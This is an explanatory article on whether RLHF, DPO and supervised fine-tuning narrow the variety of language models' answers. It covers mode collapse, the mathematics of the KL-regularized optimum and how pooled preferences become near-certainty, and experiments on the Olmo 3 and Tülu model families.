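# Does Standard AI Alignment Reduce Creative and Epistemic Diversity?

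## What default alignment is and why it is said to threaten diversity

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend or value. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it mostly consists of extra training. A developer takes a model that can continue any text and trains it further until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Since 2022, users and researchers have complained that this training makes a model's answers too similar, so that a request for twenty poems, for example, produces twenty that are nearly the same. Some critics add that the answers settle on what most people already like or believe, and that the millions who write and think with the same few models will come to resemble one another. Others find the complaint exaggerated or blame something other than alignment.

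### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "river" has probability 0.6 after "Time is a", and "that" has probability 0.5 after "Time is a river", then "river that" has probability 0.3. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the possible answers as a tree. The prompt is a branching point, each path from there to an ending is one possible answer, and the probabilities of all the paths add up to one. The paths include answers from the familiar chat assistant as well as refusals, other personas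 and gibberish.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or stance. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model assigns most of the probability to one or a few of the many possible answers. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities when the model generates an answer, without changing the model.

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, whose probabilities roughly follow that text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and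 stops.

Post-training is all the training between those two answers. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or stronger models supply example answers and training raises the probability of each example, token by token. Preference training comes next. People, or an AI standing in for them, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. The language model then writes answers, and training shifts its probabilities towards those that score highly. The training objective usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting distribution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative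 to the rejected one. A newer method, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, needs no preference judgments because a program determines the reward by testing whether the sum is right or the code runs.

In Lambert's account, SFT mainly teaches the question-and-answer format, preference training mainly teaches a style, and checkable rewards improve performance where a program can verify the answer. The standard set-up rewards each answer separately, which matters especially for diversity. A model that tells every user the same joke is not penalized for the repetition, as long as the joke scores well.

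### What makes it the default

Default alignment largely follows the pattern set by InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts and the ranking set 33,000. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model to score highly on it. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in about 85% of comparisons, and contractors who had supplied no training data liked the results about as much as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues say the preferences the model learned were mostly those of the labelers and researchers, and they decline to call them "human values". They also left for later work how such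 models perform "on inputs where humans disagree about the desired behavior".

Default alignment means training one model towards one reward from pooled judgments, without specifying how to treat reasonable disagreement. Suppose three raters prefer a rhymed poem and two prefer free verse. The pooled reward is higher for rhyme, but the method doesn't specify whether the model should then write free verse in two answers out of five, just mention it, or never write it.

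The raters have changed since 2022, and some are now AI models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines Olmo 3, an open model family, stage by stage. These models learned from millions of examples written by other AI models, and in part from preference pairs judged by a GPT model. The assumption behind pooling ratings has changed less. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) observes that current pipelines tend to assume "a single, consensus notion of quality". In that study, 25 people rated each answer in a set of responses to open-ended requests, and reward models tracked the human ratings less well on answers the raters disagreed about.

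A developer can depart from the default because the alignment target (what the model is aligned to) is separate from the training method. The target might be task preferences, so that the model does what the user asks, and does it well; InstructGPT comes closest to this. It might be human values, in which case someone has to decide which humans. It might be idealized values, which people would hold after more thought and with better information. Or it might be a written standard, a document of principles against which people or an AI judge the answers. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual definition of alignment does not specify the target, and that one cannot say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. A developer who writes down how the model should handle contested questions has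 left the default, even if the training code stays the same.

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that models absorb human norms from their training text and so come out partly aligned without special effort. The term "default alignment" is unrelated to this thesis.

### How the complaint arose

In November 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, posted *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which compared davinci, an early GPT-3 base model, with the tuned text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave almost the same noncommittal reply every time, often assigning each successive token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it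 departed from the noncommittal reply.

Janus blamed RLHF, but later added a correction at the top of the post saying that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from the same company in early 2023, found that the fixation on 97 was gone in text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. Users who replied to the follow-up were not persuaded. One pointed out that its measure, the spread of probability over the next token, could miss the problem, since stories may differ word by word and still all end in a wedding party. The same user reported that text-davinci-003 was much worse than text-davinci-002 at writing varied poetry. The exchange could not settle the cause because it relied on a handful of prompts and on models whose training OpenAI had only partly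 described. It did give a reason to suspect supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, and later experiments have supported that suspicion.

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that over 90% of them were the same 25 jokes. The essayist Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, collects user complaints, including that models drift back into rhyme when asked for unrhymed verse. Gwern suggests that developers leave the problem alone because tuning improves each answer a user sees, while the loss of variety shows only across a large collection of answers, which hardly anybody examines.

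Researchers began studying the question in 2024. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), an early academic treatment, examined the author that a story implies. Its premise was that alignment had given models one consistent persona, whereas earlier models had many incoherent ones. Jiang and colleagues sampled more than 70 models in 2025, and Karouzos and colleagues followed 13 versions of a single model family through its training in 2026. The first full-scale rebuttal had appeared by September 2026. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reworked the Hivemind analysis and concluded that the published evidence does not establish the effect, though they did not claim to have shown that it is absent.

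### Four things called diversity

People disagree partly because they use "diversity" to mean different things. It can mean variety among one model's answers to the same prompt, or variety between the answers of different models. Jiang and colleagues measure these two separately. It can also mean the range of viewpoints a model expresses on a contested question, or variety in what people produce when they work with a model.

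One of these kinds of diversity can fall while another holds steady. The reply about bugs hardly varied from one draw to the next, yet every version said that there is no one answer. Ten models could each repeat a single answer and still give ten different answers between them. Writers who discard most of an assistant's suggestions may produce varied books even if the suggestions are monotonous. Even for a single model, the result depends on what one measures. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made the wording of Olmo 3's answers more varied but their meaning less varied.

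### The charge in five premises

Rios-Sialer makes most of the case against homogenization in one place. Spelled out as a charge against default alignment, it needs five premises:

1. Post-training narrows a model's answers to questions that have many good answers.
2. The narrowing favours majority or typical answers.
3. Different models narrow in the same direction.
4. People who use the models take up the result.
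5. The loss harms collective creativity or inquiry.

Some critics don't need all five claims. If most of the world's users relied on one model, its omissions would matter even if rival models didn't share them. A worry about creative sameness doesn't depend on the claim about majorities, because a million stories with the same plot are equally alike whether that plot is eccentric or ordinary.

The claim that post-training narrows answers is the best supported of the five. Karouzos and colleagues found that two fully post-trained Olmo 3 assistants kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Defenders answer that much of this loss is quality control, since a base model's answers vary partly because so many of them are wrong. The same study tested this on tasks with checkable answers by counting variety among correct answers only. About 83% of the loss remained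 on a benchmark of instructions with strict format rules, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. The defence is therefore partly right, to a degree that depends on the task. Critics chiefly care about poems and political questions, though, which have no answer key. Settling the point there requires comparing the same model before and after each stage of training, among answers that readers judge equally good.

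Typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer text that feels familiar, may explain why the answers that survive alignment are the typical ones. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) predicts that DPO will cut variety below the level SFT leaves, because preference data carry this bias. Work by Chakraborty and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, finds that RLHF with a single reward can amplify a majority preference to near-total dominance. The usual reply is that models favour typical answers even before alignment. Rios-Sialer himself calls the pull towards dominant patterns in the training text the primary homogenization, and post-training a secondary one on top of it. Neither explanation easily fits the tuned model's preference for 97, a number the base model did not favour. Janus found the two models' rankings of numbers to be generally unrelated, so narrowing can evidently land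 on an arbitrary answer. Experiments could separate these possibilities if researchers knew beforehand how raters divide, then counted whose preferred answers were left after training.

The most criticized claim is that different models converge on similar answers. Jiang and colleagues' Hivemind study scored how similar in meaning different models' answers were, on a scale where identical texts get 1, and found averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. These figures mean little without a baseline for the similarity expected if the models had not converged. Schaeffer and colleagues built one from pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs passed the 0.8 mark that the Hivemind study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.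 Neither side has a matched pool of human answers to the same prompts, which would do the most to settle how unusual the models are.

One objection is that users are free to ask a model for something other than its default output. Schaeffer and colleagues report that changes to the prompt reliably raise measured variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no remedy at the time of use is enough by itself, but they tested only suppressing the model's written-out reasoning, not asking it for several different ideas. Even a remedy that works helps only the users who apply it, and Jiang and colleagues object to leaving that burden on users. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that assign people to write with or without a model and then compare the variety of each group's work as a whole. Padmakumar and He found that people produced less varied content when they wrote with a model,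 and Anderson and colleagues found that people produced less distinct ideas when they brainstormed with ChatGPT.

Finally, Rios-Sialer argues that losing diversity is harmful because rare cases carry information that common ones lack and often dominate outcomes. For example, unusual users drive product innovation, and edge cases decide whether a self-driving car is safe. He adds that minorities leave faint traces that a model can easily erase, and he expects people to become less able over time to interpret their own experience or imagine alternatives. Much of this is analogy, and the safety of self-driving cars is not evidence of how many kinds of story a culture needs. Sameness is also sometimes the right result. If the evidence makes a claim 80% likely, an assistant should answer "probably" to everyone rather than tell one user in five that the claim is false. The premise therefore depends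 on when the benefit of variety to a group outweighs the time spent on worse ideas, and the evidence for that has to come from models and experiments in which whole groups search for an answer.

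## Theory: why optimizing one reward narrows a model's answers

The best balance between a high reward and a low KL penalty has an exact mathematical solution, so one can calculate how much variety a perfectly trained model would keep. Under common settings it would keep very little, because modest differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. Real training doesn't always reach this solution.

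### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let base(y) be the probability of answer y under the model that enters preference training, π(y) its probability under the trained model, and r(y) its reward. RLHF searches for the π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, base)

KL(π, base) is the average of ln(π(y)/base(y)) over the answers the trained model writes. It equals zero when the two models agree. The reward weight β sets the exchange rate: the larger it is, the less reward the model gives up by moving away from its starting point. The solution is

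π(y) = base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO has the same solution. In practice the "base" in this formula has usually gone through SFT already, so the calculation begins after SFT has removed whatever variety it removes.

Many papers multiply the penalty by β instead, so a small β means strong pressure from the reward. A β of 0.1 in those papers is equivalent to 10 here, and 0.01 to 100. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses the same convention as the formulas above, and the figures below from other papers are converted to it.

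Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the optimal model writes the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Adding the penalty makes the optimal model a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(β × r(y)) as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. How much diversity it preserves depends on β and the size of the reward gaps, and they concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

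### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Reward models usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap r(A) − r(B) that fits their pooled votes is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the base model is equally likely to write A or B, the trained model's odds in favour of A are exp(0.405 × β), or 1.5^β. A's share of the answers is then 60% at β = 1, 98.3% at β = 10 and 99.97% at β = 20.

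Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two answers. An answer's optimal probability is proportional to its base probability multiplied by the share of raters who prefer it, with that share raised to the power β. They say β is usually set between 10 and 100. They treat this as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The table gives answer A's share when the base model gives both answers equal probability.

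| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 83% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the split among the raters, and only because the base model gives A and B equally often. If the base model gave A just 1% of the time, training with β = 10 would raise A's share to 37%, so B would still be the more common answer even though 60% of raters prefer A. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer who rescales the rewards before training can't predict the outcome from β alone.

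The effect is stronger still when there are many acceptable answers. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write any of 1,000 poems, and two raters in three prefer one poem to each of the others, which are tied. At β = 10 the trained model writes that poem 51% of the time, and at β = 20 it writes it 99.9% of the time. The penalty does little to prevent this, because always writing the favourite poem adds only ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the KL term. Dividing by a β of 10 gives a penalty of 0.69, which is almost exactly the poem's gain in reward over the others.

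The same arithmetic applies to viewpoints. Dierking and colleagues consider a question on which every answer from one perspective earns at least Δ more reward than every answer from the opposing one. Training then multiplies the odds in favour of the first perspective by at least exp(β × Δ), so a slight majority in the pooled data can become a strong default in the model's answers.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. This seems to contradict Korbak and colleagues because the two papers make different comparisons. The penalty keeps more variety than optimizing reward alone would, but at the usual settings it keeps much less than the raters' disagreement would justify. Slocum and colleagues also point out that the KL term combines the spread of the trained model's answers with how likely those answers were under the base model. A single setting controls both,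 so a developer who strengthens the penalty to keep variety also pulls the model back towards the base model's habits, good and bad. Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, sets the two separately.

### More than two answers and more than one group

Pooling raters' preferences favours the majority's choice between two answers, but not necessarily among three or more. Slocum and colleagues cite Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), who analyse reward fitting as a case of the Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

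Suppose five raters compare every pair of three poems. Three of them rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A wins six comparisons, B wins seven and C wins two. The Borda count, which ranks answers by their number of wins, therefore puts B first, although three of the five raters like A best and A would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same ranking because it adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. It gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's. If the base model is equally likely to produce each poem and β = 10, the optimized model produces B about 95% of the time and A about 5%.

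Pooled training therefore favours whichever answer wins the most comparisons, which may be a compromise that nobody ranks last rather than the majority's first choice. B may be the sensible choice for an assistant that must give everyone the same answer, but the model still gives that one answer almost every time. Slocum and colleagues extend their theorem to many answers, with each answer's share of first choices raised to the power β, but they assume that a single scale of merit fits the whole population's preferences, and no such scale fits these five raters.

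A single scale causes a further problem when a population contains distinct groups. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites Chakraborty and colleagues for the view that one reward model is inadequate for diverse preferences. For example, two populations of 100 people might ask for comments on their writing. In the first, 60 people always want blunt criticism and 40 always want gentle criticism. In the second, everyone is unsure and chooses blunt criticism 60% of the time. The pooled votes are identical, so the fitted gap is 0.405 in both cases. This number is a fair summary of the unsure population, but in the divided one it ranks the answers wrongly for 40 people, and reversing it would rank them wrongly for the other 60.

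The reward can depend on the prompt, so the difficulty shrinks when the prompt reveals what the user wants, as "be brutal" does. If the user just pastes in a draft, default alignment amplifies the pooled preference.

### A target that is narrow to begin with

Researchers often blame lost variety on flaws in training, such as too little exploration or the wrong kind of penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself often specifies a narrow result, so that flawless training would produce one too. Their argument compares two answers under the optimum. Z cancels, which leaves

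π(y₁)/π(y₂) = base(y₁)/base(y₂) × exp(β × (r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

If the two answers are equally likely under the base model, their relative probability after optimization depends only on the reward gap and grows exponentially with it. At β = 1,000, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely. A gap that small could easily be an error in the reward model.

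If two answers earn equal rewards, β drops out and the trained model keeps the base model's ratio between them. This is usually the case with checkable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. A base model that writes one valid proof 99 times as often as another will still do so after ideal training, at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because the rarer proof stays rare. This is a weaker objection to alignment than the case of unequal rewards, because training removes only wrong answers and neither adds nor reduces variety among the correct ones.

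When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In one simulation, one good answer earned a reward of 1.0 and another earned 0.75, but the base model was nearly seven times as likely to give the second. The formula predicts that the two will be equally likely at β = 7.6, and in the simulation the most likely answer switched from the second to the first between β = 6.7 and β = 10. Raising β further makes the higher-scoring answer dominate, while lowering it makes the second answer more likely again and produces more of the base model's poor answers.

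One natural response is to change the penalty. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the base model's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues find that forward KL gives reward training a different optimum, but one that can be just as narrow. Many researchers expect it to preserve more variety because it heavily penalizes a model for abandoning anything the base model would write. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) disagrees with GX-Chen and colleagues in the case of checkable rewards, arguing that researchers have neglected alternative penalties as a way to limit the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues prefer to change the reward. They raise it for good answers that the base model seldom writes, until every answer above a quality threshold is equally likely at the optimum. This small change can make the optimum varied, which suggests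 that narrow answers result from how developers usually specify the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Why familiar answers have an advantage

The equal-reward case leaves a puzzle. If a thousand poems are equally good and earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's variety among them, yet poems are one of the things that users complain about most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, because of typicality bias, raters don't in fact reward such poems equally. They cite psychological findings that people come to like what they have met before and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. They model the reward as

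r(y) = merit(y) + α × ln base(y)

plus a noise term. The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, and α measures how strongly raters favour it. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π(y) = base(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × merit(y)) / Z

Among answers of equal merit, training therefore raises each base probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to one. If the base model gives three jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a power of 3 turns these shares into 78%, 17% and 5%. This is like lowering the temperature, but for whole answers instead of single tokens. It can happen even when all raters agree and the reward model fits their preferences perfectly, because they may all slightly prefer the familiar.

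Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness scores. The answer to which a base model assigned higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

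A bigger worry than chance is that two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and a base model may well assign clear prose a higher probability. Part of the measured α could then reflect a reasonable preference for good writing. Correctness is also a poor measure of merit for jokes and poems, where the theory matters most. A stricter test would ask ordinary raters to choose between answers that experts had matched for overall quality.

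The estimates also can't go directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity as the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average corresponds to 0.0057 on the whole-answer log-probability. Taken at face value, that gives a power of only 1.06 at β = 10 and 1.57 at β = 100, and the power of 3 in the joke example would need a β of about 350. A small power can still matter for long texts, because their base probabilities differ so widely. If the tokens of one 100-token answer are typically 1.5 times as probable as those of another, the bias at β = 10 multiplies the more familiar answer's existing advantage by about ten. The evidence supports a bias towards familiar text, but it doesn't establish how much of the sameness in released models comes from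 that bias.

### How far the theory describes real training

The formula describes where training would end if the model could represent any set of probabilities and training continued until nothing improved. Actual runs may stop well short of that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on chat prompts with a learned reward and two standard algorithms, and it did not collapse to a single answer. On a test set of creative requests, variety of meaning fell by about 12%, but variety of wording increased. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell only slightly, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other.

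Training can also end up narrower than the optimum. In another of their experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. The optimum keeps the base model's ratio of ones to twos. Yet across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. That is narrower than the optimum unless the base model's ratio was already extremely lopsided.

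*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes the narrowing to how each training step updates the model. In a simplified model, each step raises an answer's underlying score in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose a model gives correct answer A half the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 20%. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. A's score rises at a rate of 0.10 and B's at 0.06, so A pulls ahead although the two are equally good. Each step favours A more as its lead grows. The mechanism requires some answers to earn less than others, because every advantage is zero when all rewards are equal.

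Sinha and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world with four equally rewarded regions. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, came to favour one region even with a bonus for varied behaviour. Their derivation leaves out the KL penalty, which they describe as merely opposing the collapse. The derivation therefore doesn't refute the formula for the optimum, but it helps explain why a weakly penalized run might lose more variety than the formula implies.

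*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum gives every answer some probability if the base model does. The paper concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the probability can still be tiny. In the 60/40 example at β = 20, B keeps 0.03% of the answers, so a user would see it about once in 3,300 attempts. The result is more useful as a reason to think that variety may be recoverable. Each prompt has its own optimum, so narrow answers to a neutral prompt don't imply that the model can't produce the alternatives when asked for them. Zhang and colleagues rely on this in verbalized sampling, which prompts a model for several answers and their probabilities.

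The same amplification is useful when a question has a correct answer. If 60% of raters recognize the correct answer to a sum, a model that gives it 98.3% of the time is better than one that matches the raters. Slocum and colleagues accept this. In one common preference dataset, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and much of the disagreement appears to be random error. Giving the majority extra weight filters out such error, much as a vote would. In their mathematics tests, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and more varied models did better only on hard problems with many attempts. Korbak and colleagues add that even for tasks with one best output, such as translation, a spread of probabilities is worth keeping because it shows how uncertain the model is.

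Pairwise votes don't record why people disagreed. A 60/40 split between two answers to an arithmetic problem produces the same reward gap as a 60/40 split between two poems, and training amplifies both splits by the same factor. A developer who wants certainty in arithmetic and variety in poems needs information beyond the pooled votes to tell the two cases apart.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to SFT, which uses no reward. A perfectly trained SFT model gives answers in the same proportions as its training examples. It gives each of ten answers a tenth of the time if they appear equally often for a prompt, and gives the same answer every time if the data contain only one, as Dierking and colleagues note for their own set-up. How much SFT narrows a model therefore depends on how varied the examples are, and we can only learn whether it removes more variety than the preference training that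 follows by measuring actual training runs.

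## Training experiments: when variety and minority perspectives are lost

In the open model family Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety along one training route, while fine-tuning and preference training both reduced it along another. Karouzos and colleagues could compare the stages because the developers released a copy of the model after each one. Their April 2026 comparison shows when the variety was lost, but not whether training created the sameness or exposed preferences that the base model already had. A paper published that August argues for the second explanation.

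### Three routes from one base model

The study covers 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 were trained from it in three ways.

The Think models learn to reason at length before answering. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million worked answers from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then go through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers without a KL penalty. The Instruct models answer directly. They start from the Think model as it stood after SFT and go through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. They then go through DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

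Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, which included summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They deleted the written-out reasoning and compared the final answers on four measures. The first counts distinct word sequences. The second uses another model to represent each answer's meaning as a point, then averages the distance between pairs, which is 0 for identical answers. The third, the Vendi score, converts those distances into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16. The fourth uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradict or imply each other, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications.

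The table gives the average variety of meaning after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and little afterwards. The Instruct model lost 38% during SFT, another 23 percentage points during direct preference optimization (DPO), and 5 more during reinforcement learning. The Vendi score, which estimates how many different answers a set contains, was about 3.4 for 16 answers from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 answers from either finished assistant.

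The Instruct route starts from the Think model after SFT, and its second round of SFT raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. Fine-tuning on broader data can therefore restore variety that narrower data removed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the earlier loss to using only two teachers, and they advise developers who value variety to draw examples from many models. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether the examples contain reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Isolating it would require training runs that use the same prompts and number of examples and vary only the source of the answers.

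The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also learned less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In Instruct's training, the same reinforcement learning method removed 37% of the base model's variety on those problems.

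### What the lost variety was worth

The trade-off between quality and variety is greatest in fiction. On a set of story prompts, the base model's 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories by the Vendi score, while those from each of the two finished assistants were equivalent to about 2.6. Variety of meaning fell by 63%. Yet an AI judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half their comparisons with the base model, so their stories were no better.

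A base model is easy to beat, since nobody has trained it to write a story on request. The judge also compared stories in pairs, so we can't tell whether the base model's few good stories differed from one another as much as its many poor ones. The assistants' stories still contradicted each other slightly more often than they implied each other, so their events differed even as their general content converged.

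Karouzos and colleagues separated quality control from real narrowing on tasks with checkable answers by comparing the decline in variety among all 16 answers with the decline among the correct ones. For instance, if variety fell by 0.20 overall and by 0.12 among correct answers, 60% of the loss would be real narrowing. Real narrowing made up 83% of the loss on strict format instructions, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, 38% on short programs, and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. On a separate measure of program structure, however, the Think model's correct HumanEval programs closely resembled one another.

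Losing variety among correct answers matters even when nobody cares about style, because it reduces the accuracy gained from voting. Voting is a common method that samples many answers and takes the most frequent. On GSM8K it improved the base model's score by 24% and the Think model's by 0.4%. Think had less room to improve, but the more varied model also gained more when two models were equally accurate. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained 15% from voting, while the Think model gained 7%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions play on popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

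Think's losses were largest on TruthfulQA (79%) and PRISM (78%), a set of prompts about contested topics. Its answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted each other on balance, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think was expressing several positions or was inconsistent, and their measures don't show which positions disappeared.

### The river and the sandwich

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that models learn to converge on similar answers during pretraining, and that SFT only reveals and strengthens this tendency. They first tested two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3 after each training stage, sampling 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from the Hivemind study. After SFT, the average similarity between answers to the same request was already about 0.8 for the Olmo models and 0.7 for the Tülu models. After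 the final stage, it was between 0.81 and 0.84 for all four models.

Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest, but this understates them for Tülu. During DPO, the similarity between its answers rose from 0.71 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.73 to 0.82 in the larger, so the average distance between answers shrank by about a third. The comparison leaves out the base models, which need special prompts to answer requests at all, so it can't show how much variety SFT removed.

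Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, also found signs that diversity is lost after instruction tuning. They had models simulate populations of individuals and compared the variation within each individual with the variation across the population. If everyone in a simulated population names a random colour each time they hear the word "justice", the answers vary but the individuals are interchangeable. The individuals have different associations if, for example, one always says blue and another always says gold. In two domains with data on real people, models aligned with human or AI feedback were generally less diverse than their instruction-tuned counterparts, and no model was as diverse as people.

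To find out what SFT can add, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples from a small public dataset and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of these metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the researchers expected the model to favour. They asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each topic. It usually described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph, doubt as a shadow and language as a map, while its metaphors for hope varied more. The fine-tuning data contained none of these pairings, so they must have come from pretraining.

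They next added one extra metaphor per topic to the training set and trained the model afresh. In separate runs, the added image was the model's first choice, its second choice, its sixth choice or a food it had never mentioned. When the added image was the model's first choice, it appeared in between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. A sixth choice appeared in at most 12%, and the model did not pick up the food images at all. For example, the training set compared time to a sandwich whose bread has gone soft by noon, but the model still called time a river in 48% of its answers, even though the test prompt repeated the training prompt word for word.

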